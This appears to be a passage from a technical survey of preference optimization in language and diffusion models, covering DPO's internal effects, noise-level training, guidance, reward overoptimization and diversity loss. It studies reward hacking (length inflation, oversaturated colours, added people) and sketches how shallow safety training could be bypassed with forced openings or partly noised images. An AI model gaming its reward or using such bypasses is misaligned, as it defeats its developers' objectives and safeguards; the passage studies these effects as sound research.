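*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of DPO's internal effects, used DPO to make a language model less toxic. Each neuron in the network adds a fixed vector to the hidden state when it is active, and some neurons' vectors promote toxic words. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO leaves these neurons in place and shifts weights in earlier layers so that the neurons activate less. The model keeps its capacity for toxic text but bypasses it, so toxic behavior would be easy to restore.

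*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of the effect this explains. For each of several models, the researchers selected the 256 neurons whose vectors were most similar to a learned "toxic" direction. They then ran each model as it was before DPO, but set the activations of those neurons to their post-DPO values. This dampening produced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity that full DPO training did, depending on the model. The bypass is therefore real but accounts for only a small part of the effect, and most of the change must come from elsewhere in the network.

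Two studies from 2026 describe the change as movement along directions in the hidden state. *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from the same geometry as the analysis of likelihood displacement, in which training on two tokens moves the final hidden state along the difference between their vectors. A small DPO update therefore acts roughly like

hidden state after DPO ≈ hidden state before DPO + α · d

where d is a fixed direction and α is the size of the shift. The derivation covers a single choice between two tokens, and the paper uses it as a baseline for a method whose shift depends on the context. It is a useful approximation for small changes, but a long answer involves hundreds of such choices.

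*The Value Axis* (2026) studies a direction in a model's activations that indicates whether the model is on the right track. Researchers used DPO to train 50 models, each to prefer a particular word. In 44 of them, that word scored highest on the axis more often than before training, and the average rise across all 50 was 15.2 percentage points. However, pushing the preferred option's activations along the axis did not make the model choose that option more often. DPO evidently changes this internal signal, but the signal may reflect the preference without causing the choice.

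### Why layout comes before detail

A diffusion model determines a picture's layout at high noise levels and its detail at low ones. Suppose a bright sky and a dark field differ by 1 in brightness, and the noise on each pixel has a standard deviation of 5. A single pixel then gives almost no information about which region it belongs to. But averaging over a patch of 32 by 32 pixels divides the standard deviation by 32, to about 0.16, which makes the difference clear. The network can therefore make out large shapes first during sampling, and fine texture appears only when little noise remains.

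The sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1000 and ends with a clean picture at t = 0, so an "early timestep" can mean an early moment in sampling, when noise is high, or a small value of t, when noise is low. The two main studies of this question use the phrase in opposite senses.

### The weak signal at high noise

Kang and colleagues divided the noise levels into ten intervals and measured the implicit reward in each on 5,000 human-labelled pairs. The implicit reward at a given noise level is how much lower the trained model's denoising error is than the reference model's. At high noise, the rewards were smaller and ranked the two pictures correctly less often. Preference training therefore seemed to have worked least well at the noise levels where a picture's content takes shape.

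Part of the difference in size comes from the unit of measurement. The network predicts noise, but each prediction implies a guess at the clean picture, and the two errors are related by

squared error in the noise = (αₜ² / σₜ²) · squared error in the picture

When αₜ is 0.1, the factor is about 0.01, so a large error in the predicted picture barely changes the denoising error. Two models could predict very different layouts and still have nearly equal denoising errors. This doesn't explain the lower accuracy, because a common scale factor doesn't change which picture ranks higher. The simplest explanation is that heavy noise hides many of the differences between two pictures, which leaves less to learn from.

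Kang and colleagues measured a model trained with their own moving reference model. Ordinary Diffusion-DPO would have been a poor subject, since the released SD1.5 checkpoint ranked only 48.3% of such pairs correctly over all noise levels, no better than guessing. Their own model reached 60.1%. Yet the released checkpoint's pictures score better than the original model's. DPO seems able to improve a diffusion model's pictures without teaching it to rank pictures by denoising error, which is what the loss nominally trains it to do.

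To correct the imbalance, they trained more often at high noise levels and weighted those levels more heavily in the loss. The table shows how often pictures from each version of SD1.5 scored higher than the original model's, averaged over five automatic scores.

| | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 69.4% |
| More training at high noise | 67.8% |
| Moving reference model | 76.8% |
| Moving reference, more training at high noise | 77.0% |
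| Moving reference, more training and larger weight at high noise | 78.8% |

Without the moving reference, extra training at high noise made the results worse. With it, the two changes together added only 2 points, whereas the moving reference had added more than 7. The larger weight multiplies β, which makes the push fade sooner, so it may also work differently from what its name suggests. Kang and colleagues found that it reduced the model's drift at high noise, which they think prevents overfitting. So the gain isn't evidence that the high noise levels simply needed a stronger preference signal.

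### Instability at low noise

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, found problems at the other end of the scale. An earlier version of their method was called SDPO, for importance-sampled DPO, but it is unrelated to Diffusion-SDPO, which Fu and colleagues use to limit the dispreferred picture's gradient.

Importance sampling is a standard correction for learning from data that the current model didn't produce. Here it compares two probabilities for the same small denoising step:

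w(t) = probability under the model / probability under the forward process

The second probability is conditioned on the finished picture. A low w means the model would be unlikely to take the step shown in the training example. On SD1.5, weights below 0.9 occurred only for t between 0 and 63, where the picture is almost clean. This is probably because the random part of each step is tiny there, so even a slight difference in where the step is centred changes its probability a lot.

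The researchers then tracked the implicit rewards during training. When they included all noise levels, the rewards fluctuated and fell for both preferred and dispreferred pictures, again showing displacement. Leaving out the lowest levels made training steadier and widened the gap between the two rewards, but both still fell. The preferred pictures' reward rose only when the researchers recalculated the weights during training and dropped whichever levels currently had low weights. Displacement in SD1.5 therefore also occurs outside the final, nearly clean steps, although these steps make training less stable.

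The table gives scores on VBench, an automatic benchmark for generated video. The "clipped" version multiplies the loss by w, which is kept within a narrow range around 1.

| | Original model | Diffusion-DPO | Clipped | SIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B, 500 steps | 80.91 | 81.16 | 81.37 | 81.53 |
| CogVideoX-2B, 1,000 steps | 80.91 | 67.28 | 81.46 | 81.68 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.91 | 82.02 | 82.17 | 82.28 |
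| Wan2.1-1.3B | 84.26 | 84.41 | 84.54 | 84.78 |

Apart from Diffusion-DPO's collapse at 1,000 steps, the differences are small, so the main benefit is stability. On SD1.5, PickScore rose from 20.97 with Diffusion-DPO to 21.57 with clipping, the simpler version, and 21.68 with SIPO. Clipping therefore accounts for most of the gain.

The reason SIPO adds a further improvement is less clear. Its published formula multiplies the term inside the logistic function by the clipped inverse of w, which gives low noise levels slightly more weight instead of less. The team intends this factor to correct for outdated data. The earlier version also helped language models, which have no noise levels, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to diffusion. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it won 43.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, after adjustment for answer length, compared with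 40.3% for DPO.

The two studies use opposite terms but give similar advice. Kang and colleagues train more at high noise, and Yang and colleagues train less at very low noise. Both shift training away from the final denoising steps, though their evidence that this helps is stronger for stability than for quality.

### Preference alignment as guidance

In February 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed to treat the whole effect of preference training as something to add during sampling. The idea comes from classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions. Jiang and colleagues do the same with a preference-tuned model and the original one:

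prediction used = ε_ref + w · (ε_tuned − ε_ref)

The user chooses this w, which is not an importance weight. At w = 0 the sampler uses the original model, and at w = 1 it uses the tuned one. Values between 0 and 1 weaken the effect of preference training, and values above 1 push further in the direction training moved the model.

There is a neat connection with β. Combining the predictions in this way samples approximately from

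p_ref(x) · (p_tuned(x) / p_ref(x))^w

At DPO's theoretical optimum, the ratio in brackets is proportional to exp(r/β), so raising it to the power w has the same effect as dividing β by w. Someone who wants stronger or weaker alignment can therefore change w instead of retraining the model.

In practice, β and w are not interchangeable. When Kang and colleagues retrained SD1.5 with β lowered from 5,000 to 1,000, its average win rate rose only from 69.4% to 69.5%. Training stops long before the theoretical optimum, so β affects the result less than the formula suggests, whereas w amplifies whatever change training has produced.

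The next table shows win rates against the original model, averaged over six automatic scores and two prompt sets. The contrastive version takes the difference between a model fine-tuned on preferred pictures and one fine-tuned on dispreferred pictures.

| | SDXL | SD1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 65.2% | 63.8% |
| Guidance | 70.3% | 63.7% |
| Contrastive guidance | 70.8% | 68.8% |
| DPO, with guidance added | 74.8% | 66.1% |

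Plain guidance beats DPO on SDXL but only ties with it on SD1.5. The DPO results come from released models, while the guidance uses models that Jiang and colleagues trained with a much lower effective learning rate, so the comparison also reflects different training. The method is partly meant to allow such light training, because a lightly trained model has had less chance to overfit and the guidance weight w can make up for its small change. Scores rose until w reached about 6 and then fell, and they fell less when the tuned model had trained for fewer steps. At high values of w, the pictures looked less natural and eventually became chaotic.

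The last row of the table shows that the difference between two models can also improve a third, in this case one already trained with DPO. Jiang and colleagues use a linear approximation to explain why guidance from lightly trained models outperforms DPO. If training changes the weights only slightly, the change in the prediction is nearly proportional to the change in the weights, and enlarging the change in the prediction relies on features the original model already has. *MetaSteer*'s formula for language models rests on a similar assumption, but a single fixed vector is a much simpler description than a difference in predictions, which varies with the prompt, the noise level and the noisy image.

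Using two models doubles sampling time. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by training a single model to imitate the combined predictions, but this fixed the strength again. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* uses the contrast in training from the start. It also fine-tunes one model on preferred pictures and another on dispreferred ones, but uses their predictions, instead of the true noise, as targets at each noise level. Another version needs no preference labels and obtains the worse prediction by giving the original model a degraded prompt.

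### The same adjustment for text

The guidance formula has an exact counterpart for a single token. A language model's scores before the softmax are called logits, and one can combine the tuned and untuned models' logits in the same way. Each token's new probability is then proportional to

p_ref · (p_tuned / p_ref)^w

Suppose the original model starts its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time, and preference training changes this to 20% and 80%. Mixing at w = 0.5 gives "Sorry" a probability of 62%, and w = 2 gives it 96%.

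For complete outputs, the formula is approximate in both kinds of model. In a language model, mixing logits renormalizes the probabilities at every token without accounting for how good the possible continuations are. In a diffusion model, combining predictions for noisy pictures is not quite the same as reweighting finished pictures and then adding noise. The two versions are therefore closely parallel, more so than log-probability and denoising error, because neither version needs the likelihood of a finished output.

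Too large a w can also cause problems in text. If training raises a nonsensical token's probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100. At w = 3, the token's unnormalized weight becomes 1, the same as for a token that was certain before training.

The effect of w is also limited by where preference training changed the model. If the tuned and untuned models differ mainly in the first few tokens, a larger w makes refusals more likely at the start but hardly affects an answer that has already begun badly. One could instead adjust the hidden state. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a vector to it, multiplied by an adjustable factor, and plots how the model's preference for a behaviour and its general usefulness change with that factor.

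### Are early tokens like early denoising steps?

In one respect, early denoising steps are like the first tokens of a response, because both narrow what the model is likely to produce next. After "I cannot", the natural continuation is a refusal, and once the layout has two people in it, the later steps mostly add detail to them.

But a language model can't revise a token after sampling it, while a diffusion model changes the whole image at every step and can still correct some of what it did earlier. Diffusion-DPO normally draws noise levels uniformly during training, so the first sampling steps get as much training as any others. In a language model, the loss doesn't have to affect all tokens equally, and changing the opening can be enough to lower it.

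The measurements also show opposite patterns. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had its largest effect on the first tokens in the chat models they studied, whereas Kang and colleagues found the preference signal weakest in the first denoising steps. Qi and colleagues measured a distance between two models, while Kang and colleagues measured a reward whose size depends on the noise level, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But they don't yet give a basis for applying the finding about shallow alignment to image models.

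The evidence for images is also limited to denoising errors and finished pictures. The toxicity studies tried to identify the layers or neurons responsible for the change, but Kang, Yang, Jiang and their colleagues don't. The same method could work for images. Researchers would copy activations from a tuned image model into the untuned one and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. The cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture, would be an obvious place to start.

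A forced opening also has an equivalent for images. Many image tools let users start from an existing picture with some noise added, so the sampler skips the highest noise levels. If a model had learned to avoid harmful pictures only at those levels, starting from a partly noised harmful picture would bypass the training, much as a forced opening does in text. Running this test from several noise levels would show how far the training's effect extends below the highest ones.

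## Reward overoptimization in text and in images

A model's outputs can improve early in preference training and then get worse, even though the score used in training keeps rising. This is overoptimization, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score is a proxy reward, which only approximates what people want. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines a proxy as hackable if a model can maximize it while doing worse on the true reward than the reference model. This is a stricter condition than overoptimization, because an overoptimized model may still be better than the reference model.

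Overoptimization is a decline in the quality of what the model generates. Overfitting the pairs is a different problem, in which the model ranks its training pairs more accurately than new pairs of the same kind. Likelihood displacement concerns the probability of the preferred sample, so neither it nor overfitting directly describes the quality of the model's output.

DPO can overoptimize even without a separate reward model, because its implicit reward serves as the proxy. The preference pairs constrain this reward only at the outputs they contain.

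### Gold and proxy scores in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured reward overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

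They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted these curves to the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

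reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to DPO's. The second curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 20, and at about 148 the model's score has fallen back to its starting value. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

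Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered much less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

If the true reward and the proxy's error are independent and both normally distributed, choosing outputs by the proxy still improves the true reward, though by less than the proxy predicts. The gold score can fall only if the errors are worse in the outputs that optimization favors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the opposite extreme, a proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere. It ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. A rise followed by a fall is common, but the paper also cites work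 showing that the true reward can improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. In all three methods, the loss depends only on z, the difference between the implicit rewards of the two answers:

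| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) |
| IPO | (z − 1)² |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) |

The team trained models with seven values of DPO's β, which put them at different distances from the reference model. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell with all three methods. Models with a loose KL constraint performed best after training on only 25% of the data, and then declined. No pair had been repeated by that point, so repetition can't have caused the decline.

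Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that performance rises and then falls than that the curve has a logarithmic term. The results also rely on GPT-4's judgement as a substitute for people's.

The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to it. This need not contradict the earlier finding that the language model's size matters little, because in DPO the language model is also the reward model. A smaller one is therefore a weaker proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that weaker proxies lead to worse gold scores. Overoptimization was mildest with IPO, whose loss rises again once z exceeds 1. This gives training a finite target, much as Diffusion LAIR does for images.

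The best-known exploit in text is length. Human preference data often favor longer answers, and DPO exaggerates this bias. Earlier researchers had found that answers kept getting longer during DPO training even after the win rate stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models and under tighter KL constraints. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to depart from the reference model, relies on the simplest features. Penalizing length changed the curve but didn't remove the fall, and may have made it worse, so the models must have been exploiting other features too.

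They also plotted win rates against the fall in the preferred answers' log-probability. Win rates again rose at first as these answers became less likely, and declined only when the log-probability fell further. Displacement therefore occurs even while training is improving the model, so its presence alone doesn't show that a model is overoptimized.

Among language models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. Diffusion-DPO's ranking accuracy on SD1.5 also didn't reflect the quality of its images. In both cases, developers have to evaluate generated samples to know when to stop training.

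### How much optimization the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, ask how far a model should move given the number of comparisons behind its reward. In their simplified setting, the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A model that learns from M comparisons and moves at most a KL divergence of K from the original can then gain no more than

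σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a model that stays close to the original can't favor rare, excellent answers very much. The second comes from the data. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by only about σ · √(2 · log N).

Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this ceiling and may do harm. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the useful KL budget is about 8.7. Ten times as much data would raise that budget by only 2.3.

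The team tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fitted formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gold reward, and it also held with noisy labels. The law describes how much gain is possible, not how steeply quality falls afterwards. Its derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to text, so it might also hold for images, but the team tested it only on language models.

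### What image models exploit

Most of the evidence on images comes from online reinforcement learning with an explicit reward, which is closer to Gao and colleagues' experiments than to DPO. What the model exploits depends on the reward.

Learned preference scores tend to favour a particular look. According to *NormGuard* (2026), optimizing PickScore or one of the HPS models can produce excessive sharpening, colour bias and unnatural lighting. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) describes a collapse to recurring styles, colours and templates. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that optimizing HPS also produced oversaturated colours in Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model, so the effect isn't unique to diffusion.

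Other exploits involve a picture's content. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a reward model called DiNa-LRM from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and trained it on about 800,000 human comparisons. Late in reinforcement learning with this reward, at step 780, the generator sometimes added people to scenes whose prompts didn't include any. It also drifted towards an anime style when the prompt didn't specify realism. The researchers noticed that the reward model tended to score pictures with people in them higher.

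Rule-based rewards fail differently, because they check one property and ignore everything else. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone produced the right objects but with simplified or missing backgrounds. When He and colleagues used a character-recognition program to reward legible text, they got noisy pictures with blurry backgrounds. Liang and colleagues also found that hacking was usually more severe with rule-based rewards than with preference scores, and could begin very early. Rule-based rewards are therefore less reassuring for images than for mathematics or code, where users mostly want a correct answer or a working program.

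Like length in text, saturation in images is a simple feature that can raise a score without making the output more useful. An image model with a fixed output size can't produce larger images, so optimization can raise its score only through other features, such as saturation.

Some researchers trace these exploits to particular denoising steps. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore or Converge?* that a picture's structure is nearly fixed in the late steps, so training on the reward there mostly exaggerates details. This could explain sharp but distorted textures. It explains added people and missing backgrounds less convincingly, because those are matters of layout, which the model settles earlier. A related method, from *Do Less, Achieve More* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), stops training on the reward once it levels off along the denoising path.

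### Why Diffusion-DPO lasted longer

Shekhar, Singh and Zhang (2024) provide the most direct evidence on DPO-style methods for images in *SEE-DPO*. They fine-tuned SD1.5 with three methods. In the two online methods, D3PO and SPO, the model generated new images from 4,000 prompts, and an automatic scorer chose the better ones. D3PO used PickScore, and SPO used a version of it that can also score noisy images. The third method, Diffusion-DPO, was offline and used more than 800,000 human-labeled images from Pick-a-Pic.

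Both online methods failed early. With D3PO, the reward kept rising while the pictures became repetitive and noisy, which is overoptimization as defined above. With SPO, the scorer gave consistently low scores and the model stopped improving. Because the proxy reward didn't rise, this looks more like a breakdown in training than overoptimization. Diffusion-DPO showed neither pattern. The average pixel difference between pictures for the same prompt was 0.375 for the original model, 0.374 after Diffusion-DPO and 0.246 after D3PO.

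Shekhar and colleagues attribute Diffusion-DPO's advantage to its much larger dataset. But the methods also differed in how the images were labelled and in whether the model generated new ones during training. PickScore was trained on human choices in Pick-a-Pic, so D3PO indirectly used much of the same human data. Generating images during training can reinforce a scorer's mistakes, and this seems at least as likely a cause.

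Diffusion-DPO can be overtrained, as its failures on SD1.5 and CogVideoX-2B showed. But these failures may have other causes, such as instability at low noise levels, so we shouldn't count them all as overoptimization.

SEE-DPO's remedy is to reward entropy, which spreads probability over more outputs. With a strength of γ, the theoretical optimum becomes proportional to

( p_ref(x) · exp(r(x) / β) )^(1/(1 + γ))

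This is a flattened version of DPO's usual optimum. With γ = 3, a picture that would have been 16 times as likely as another becomes only twice as likely. PickScore rose with all three methods, from 20.31 to 20.59 for D3PO, from 20.92 to 21.30 for SPO, and from 20.79 to 21.01 for Diffusion-DPO. Diffusion-DPO improved even though it hadn't overfitted early, so some of the benefit may not come from preventing overoptimization.

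### Gold and proxy scores in image models

Gold-against-proxy curves exist for diffusion models, but they are recent and less controlled than those for text. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) plots both scores for the online method introduced in *Flow-GRPO* (2025). As the proxy score rose, the gold score soon began to decline continuously. The paper's own method, which changes how training weights and clips its updates, kept the gold score stable at a similar proxy score.

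Liu and colleagues optimized against their reward model, the proxy, and held out PickScore as the gold score. Both scores rose at first, but later the gold score stagnated or fell, while the proxy levelled off or fluctuated strongly. This resembles the curve for text, except that the proxy also stopped improving steadily.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model produced the labels used to train the proxies, so its scores were correct by definition. PickScore, the "gold" score for DiNa-LRM, doesn't have that guarantee, and it was slightly less accurate than DiNa-LRM: on four sets of human comparisons, it matched people's choices 69.5% of the time on average, against 71.5% for DiNa-LRM. When two such scorers diverge, either could be wrong, so people still have to look at the images to find out which.

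Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* how much the results depend on the choice of scorer. They optimized only CLIP score and tracked three other automatic scores. The table shows how each score changed from the original model, and the last column shows how often each scorer agreed with two sets of human preferences.

| Score | After 100 steps | 200 | 300 | 400 | Agreement with people |
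|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (optimized) | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% | 60.3% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% | 87.6% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% | 72.9% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% | 88.5% |

The gold score declines without an initial rise if it is HP but improves steadily if it is ICT, even though ICT agrees with people almost as often as HP does. ICT mainly measures prompt match, like CLIP, while HP and HPS measure human preference more broadly.

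We have found no fitted scaling law for overoptimization in diffusion models. One obstacle is measuring how far training has moved a model from the original. For language models, researchers can estimate the KL divergence directly from the probabilities of generated answers. For diffusion models, *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the sum of the divergences over all denoising steps. This sum is only an upper bound on the divergence between the output distributions, so two models whose outputs are equally far from the original's could have different sums. Researchers could still fit a curve using the sum, but its constants might not be comparable across samplers or models.

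Even for text, Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods, because reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. So even if the same formula fit text and image models, they might overoptimize at different KL divergences.

### What a KL penalty does

The KL penalty is the standard defence against overoptimization, but evidence from both fields suggests it is weak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from the original, with or without the penalty. The penalty made training stop sooner on the same curve, so it worked like early stopping. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings.

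Liang and colleagues report that, for diffusion models, the penalty mainly slows training. When runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images showed similar reward hacking. Liu and colleagues likewise found that KL penalties, clipping and an added pretraining loss delayed reward hacking.

Other studies found that the penalty clearly helped. *Flow-GRPO* reached the same score on its training reward, GenEval, with and without the penalty (0.95). But with the penalty, PickScore on other prompts was 22.37 instead of 21.16, and both measures of image quality were higher. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) used the same reward to train a flow model that works with discrete values, and again the penalty reduced hacking and improved most other scores.

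A comparison by Yan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They trained SD1.5 on an aesthetic score with several methods until the score was close to 6.0, then measured 12 other properties. DDPO and DPOK are both reinforcement learning methods, but only DPOK has a KL penalty.

| | Original | DDPO | DPOK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (optimized) | 5.51 | 6.00 | 5.96 |
| PickScore | 21.29 | 20.99 | 21.12 |
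| HPS | 0.280 | 0.266 | 0.271 |
| ImageReward | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.793 |
| FID (lower is better) | – | 95.2 | 63.3 |
| NIQE, a measure of distortion (lower is better) | 4.13 | 6.97 | 4.80 |

DPOK did better than DDPO on 11 of the 12 other measures, all except ImageReward. The largest difference was in FID, but the table gives no FID for the original model, which suggests that FID was measured against that model's pictures. DPOK's KL penalty is meant to keep its pictures close to those, so the difference is less impressive than it looks. DPOK's PickScore and HPS were only slightly higher than DDPO's, and both were still lower than the original model's.

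These results don't necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared runs at the same KL divergence, whereas the image studies compared them at the same reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a run with a penalty reached a given proxy score at a smaller KL divergence than a run without one. If both runs were past the peak of the gold curve, the one with the penalty would have the better gold score. A penalty can therefore help at equal reward without improving the best gold score achievable at a given KL divergence.

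The conflict with Liang and colleagues is harder to resolve, because they too compared runs at similar rewards. Their comparison was qualitative, while Flow-GRPO reports scores, so the evidence that the penalty has some benefit is stronger. The benefit is probably largest for rewards like GenEval, which good and bad pictures can satisfy equally well. The penalty then favors ways of satisfying the reward that stay close to the original model and keep backgrounds intact. It can help less with a preference score, because the features that raise the score are often the ones being exploited. When Flow-GRPO used PickScore as its reward, removing the penalty didn't lower image quality, but the pictures became less varied.

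He and colleagues point out that a KL penalty also slows learning and discourages new solutions, because it holds the model near a reference that is usually not very good. *iADD* (2026) compared methods at a fixed reward and at a fixed diversity. It found that adding a penalty made training more robust to reward hacking, but the results were still worse than those of the paper's own method without a penalty.

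He and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only where they distrust the reward. For each picture, they calculate what share of the other pictures in the batch it beats on the proxy, and subtract the average share it beats on two other scorers. A picture that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 40% on the others gets an uncertainty of 0.60. Penalizing the roughly 10% of pictures with the highest uncertainty was enough to prevent hacking in their tests. They also update the reference model periodically, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling the model back to its starting point.

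In diffusion models, the KL divergence of each denoising step depends on the step's variance, a difficulty with no direct counterpart in text. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues that this makes the KL penalty too weak while the overall structure forms and too strict when only details remain. It removes the variance from the formula and applies no penalty in the late steps. Yan and colleagues do almost the reverse, keeping late steps close to what the original model would have produced. *DiverseGRPO* mainly aims to preserve varied layouts, while Yan and colleagues mainly aim to prevent exaggerated details, so the best steps to penalize may depend on which exploit the penalty is meant to prevent. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) calls the best way to retain variation an open problem.

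### Training on several rewards

A second defence is to train on several rewards that have different weaknesses. When Liang and colleagues added HPS to GenEval, the model kept the required objects and gave them richer backgrounds. Adding HPS made reward hacking milder and delayed it, but hacking still appeared if training went on long enough, so they also recommend early stopping.

Combining rewards also lowers the individual scores. When Liang and colleagues applied their method to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the model scored 0.976 on GenEval with GenEval as the only reward, and 0.924 with GenEval, HPS and CLIP combined. Its HPS score was 0.364 with HPS alone and 0.313 with the combination. The lower scores don't necessarily mean worse pictures, because part of each single-reward score may have come from exploiting the reward.

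A KL penalty can help when a model is trained on several rewards. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model on GenEval2 and several preference scores. A moderate penalty reduced early hacking of the preference scores and raised the final GenEval2 score without lowering any of the other scores.

Ba and colleagues argue that weighted sums of rewards suppress hacking only partly, because prompts differ in the highest scores that good pictures can reach. Training pushes every prompt towards the same target, so for prompts with a low maximum, the model can raise the score further only by exploiting the reward. In the loss they criticize, however, the common target is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient. The problem is that training keeps pushing scores up without limit. Their method sets a limit by using the best combinations of scores found for each prompt as the target.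 They also use a vision-language model to detect early signs of collapse, drop the reward responsible and return training to an earlier checkpoint.

Averages over many pictures can hide such failures, so they also count how many pictures improve on every reward. With their method, 48.0% of pictures beat the baseline on two rewards but only 17.1% on all four, yet human raters preferred its pictures nearly 80% of the time. Requiring improvement on every automatic score is evidently much stricter than asking people which picture they prefer.

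### How easily people notice

A blurry background or garish colours are easy to see, but a needlessly long text may still read well. A judge that shares the training data's bias toward length may even prefer the longer text.

How easily people notice reward hacking depends more on the exploit than on whether the model produces text or images. Ba and colleagues found that pictures differ only slightly from normal ones when hacking begins, so they had to collect examples of mild collapse for each reward before the vision-language model could detect it. A picture with an extra person or an anime style may also look good on its own. The problem shows only when someone compares many pictures with their prompts, just as a drift towards longer answers is easier to see in a large sample than in a single reply.

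## Mode collapse and loss of diversity

Mode collapse occurs when a model produces mostly a few types of output even though the prompt allows many. A mode is a peak in the distribution of outputs, such as one way of composing a portrait or one plot for a short story. Loss of diversity is a milder narrowing that is measurable but not severe enough to be called collapse.

Researchers use the word "collapse" for several problems. A model may produce nearly the same output every time it gets a given prompt. It may also give different prompts the same style, such as a glossy finish whether the prompt asks for Cubism or Rococo. Sometimes "collapse" means broken output, such as the noisy, repetitive pictures that D3PO produced. These problems can occur separately. For example, a model might draw a woman in twenty different poses but always light her the same way.

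The word "degenerate" adds to the confusion. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that maximizing reward alone turns a language model into a degenerate distribution. They used the word in its statistical sense, meaning that nearly all the probability ends up on very few texts, which may still be readable.

### Measuring variety

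A common way to measure the diversity of text is to generate several answers to one prompt and convert each into a vector with an embedding network, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Diversity is then one minus the average cosine similarity of all pairs. For example, three answers with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a diversity of 0.2.

The same formula works for images if an image network computes the vectors, as DINOv2 does in *It's Never Too Late* (2026). But the numbers for text and images can't be compared, because different networks may score similarity differently. One may give a similarity of 0.9 to two quite different poems about the sea, while another gives 0.6 to two photographs of the same dog. A diversity of 0.4 for images and 0.2 for text therefore doesn't mean that the images are twice as varied. At most, one can compare whether diversity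 rises or falls during training.

Findings about diversity also depend on how it is measured. Shekhar and colleagues compared pixels rather than embeddings because images from one prompt often lie close together in embedding space even when they look different. But pixel comparisons can overstate diversity, since moving an unchanged figure sideways or adding noise increases the pixel difference.

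### Narrowing at the optimum

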